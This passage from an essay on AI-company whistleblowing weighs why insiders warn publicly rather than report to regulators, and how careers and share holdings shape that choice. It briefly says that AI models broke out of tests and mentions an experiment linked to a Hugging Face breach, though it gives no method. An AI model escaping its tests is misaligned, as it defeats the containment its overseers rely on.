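Insiders with general fears about AI have mostly written essays and letters or given interviews, while formal complaints have concerned contracts, products, security and company structure. This may be because a definite wrong feels more serious, as the ratings of the four invented AI cases would suggest. A simpler explanation is that no regulator is responsible for deciding whether AI companies are moving too fast. Kokotajlo may have thought his concern was far more serious than a contract clause, but only the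 clause broke a rule that a financial regulator could enforce.

Hitzig and Kalinowski both objected to a definite decision by the company, but neither decision was clearly illegal, and both women resigned publicly instead of filing a complaint. This suggests the choice of channel depends more on whether a law applies than on whether the act is definite. However, two resignations are very little evidence, and neither decision was the kind of concealed failure that an observer would most want to report to a regulator.

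Specific incidents may also prompt employees to voice a general fear. The July letter, Coxon's resignation and Robinson's essay all came after AI models had broken out of tests, and both Marks and Robinson cited such incidents. An employee who had worried for years about losing control of AI could now point to a small example. But models were also improving quickly in those months and journalists were eager for such stories, so the incidents may not have been what changed people's minds.

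The incidents attracted wider agreement than the warnings about extinction, which the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport scorns. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that the employees who fear it are too "weird" to behave reasonably. Yet he calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face breach reckless and negligent. He and Robinson disagree about almost everything to do with the future of AI, but both condemn what OpenAI did that summer. An insider who reported such an experiment could hope for support from both sides.

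Companies have also responded differently to general warnings than to specific disclosures. When insiders warn of a general danger, executives often agree, and Altman has called for AI development to slow down. VandeHei and Allen mention critics who suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would favour them. If that suspicion is even partly right, some warnings do the employer no harm. Aschenbrenner and the three safety researchers, however, were dismissed after allegedly passing on particular documents or information. With so few cases this pattern is only tentative, but it would mean that insiders take the greatest risk when they disclose something an outsider can check.

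### The people who said nothing

The number of public warnings is a poor measure of how strongly a risk motivates people to speak up unless we also know how many people knew of it. Suppose 5,000 employees fear that AI could cause a catastrophe and 50 of them say so publicly, while 20 employees know of a hidden safety test and five report it to a regulator. The warnings would outnumber the reports by ten to one, but only 1 per cent of the worried employees would have spoken up, compared with 25 per cent of those who knew about the test. If the regulator kept the reports confidential, the public would see only the 50 warnings.

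A confidential survey of staff could supply the missing figure if most of them answered. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 employees reply and 60 of those say they would report a serious danger. The true share could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the other 900 would report, to 96 per cent, if all of them would. If a group that supports whistleblowers ran the survey, the answers would probably lean towards reporting, because people who dislike whistleblowing have less reason to reply. Even if everyone replied, the survey would mostly measure intentions, and people tend to report less often than they say they would.

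The insiders who have spoken out are also unlikely to be typical employees. Many had worked on AI safety, a field that tends to attract people who already fear a catastrophe. Newport may be unfair about their judgment, but he is probably right that their convictions are unusual. Their example shows that someone who has spent years thinking about a diffuse risk can find it serious enough to speak out about, but a colleague who came to work on advertising or data centres may hardly think about it at all.

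They also often had somewhere else to go. A competitor was ready to hire Leike, and Hitzig held a junior fellowship at Harvard (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). An engineer whose visa depends on her job, or who has a mortgage and no reputation outside the company, would give up much more.

Owning shares in the company can make an employee more or less willing to speak out. In September 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of up to $2 trillion and OpenAI one of more than $1 trillion. At those valuations, an early employee who has sold some shares may never need another salary and can risk making enemies. A colleague who joined later and cannot sell yet could lose a fortune by leaving, or by saying something that lowers the share price.
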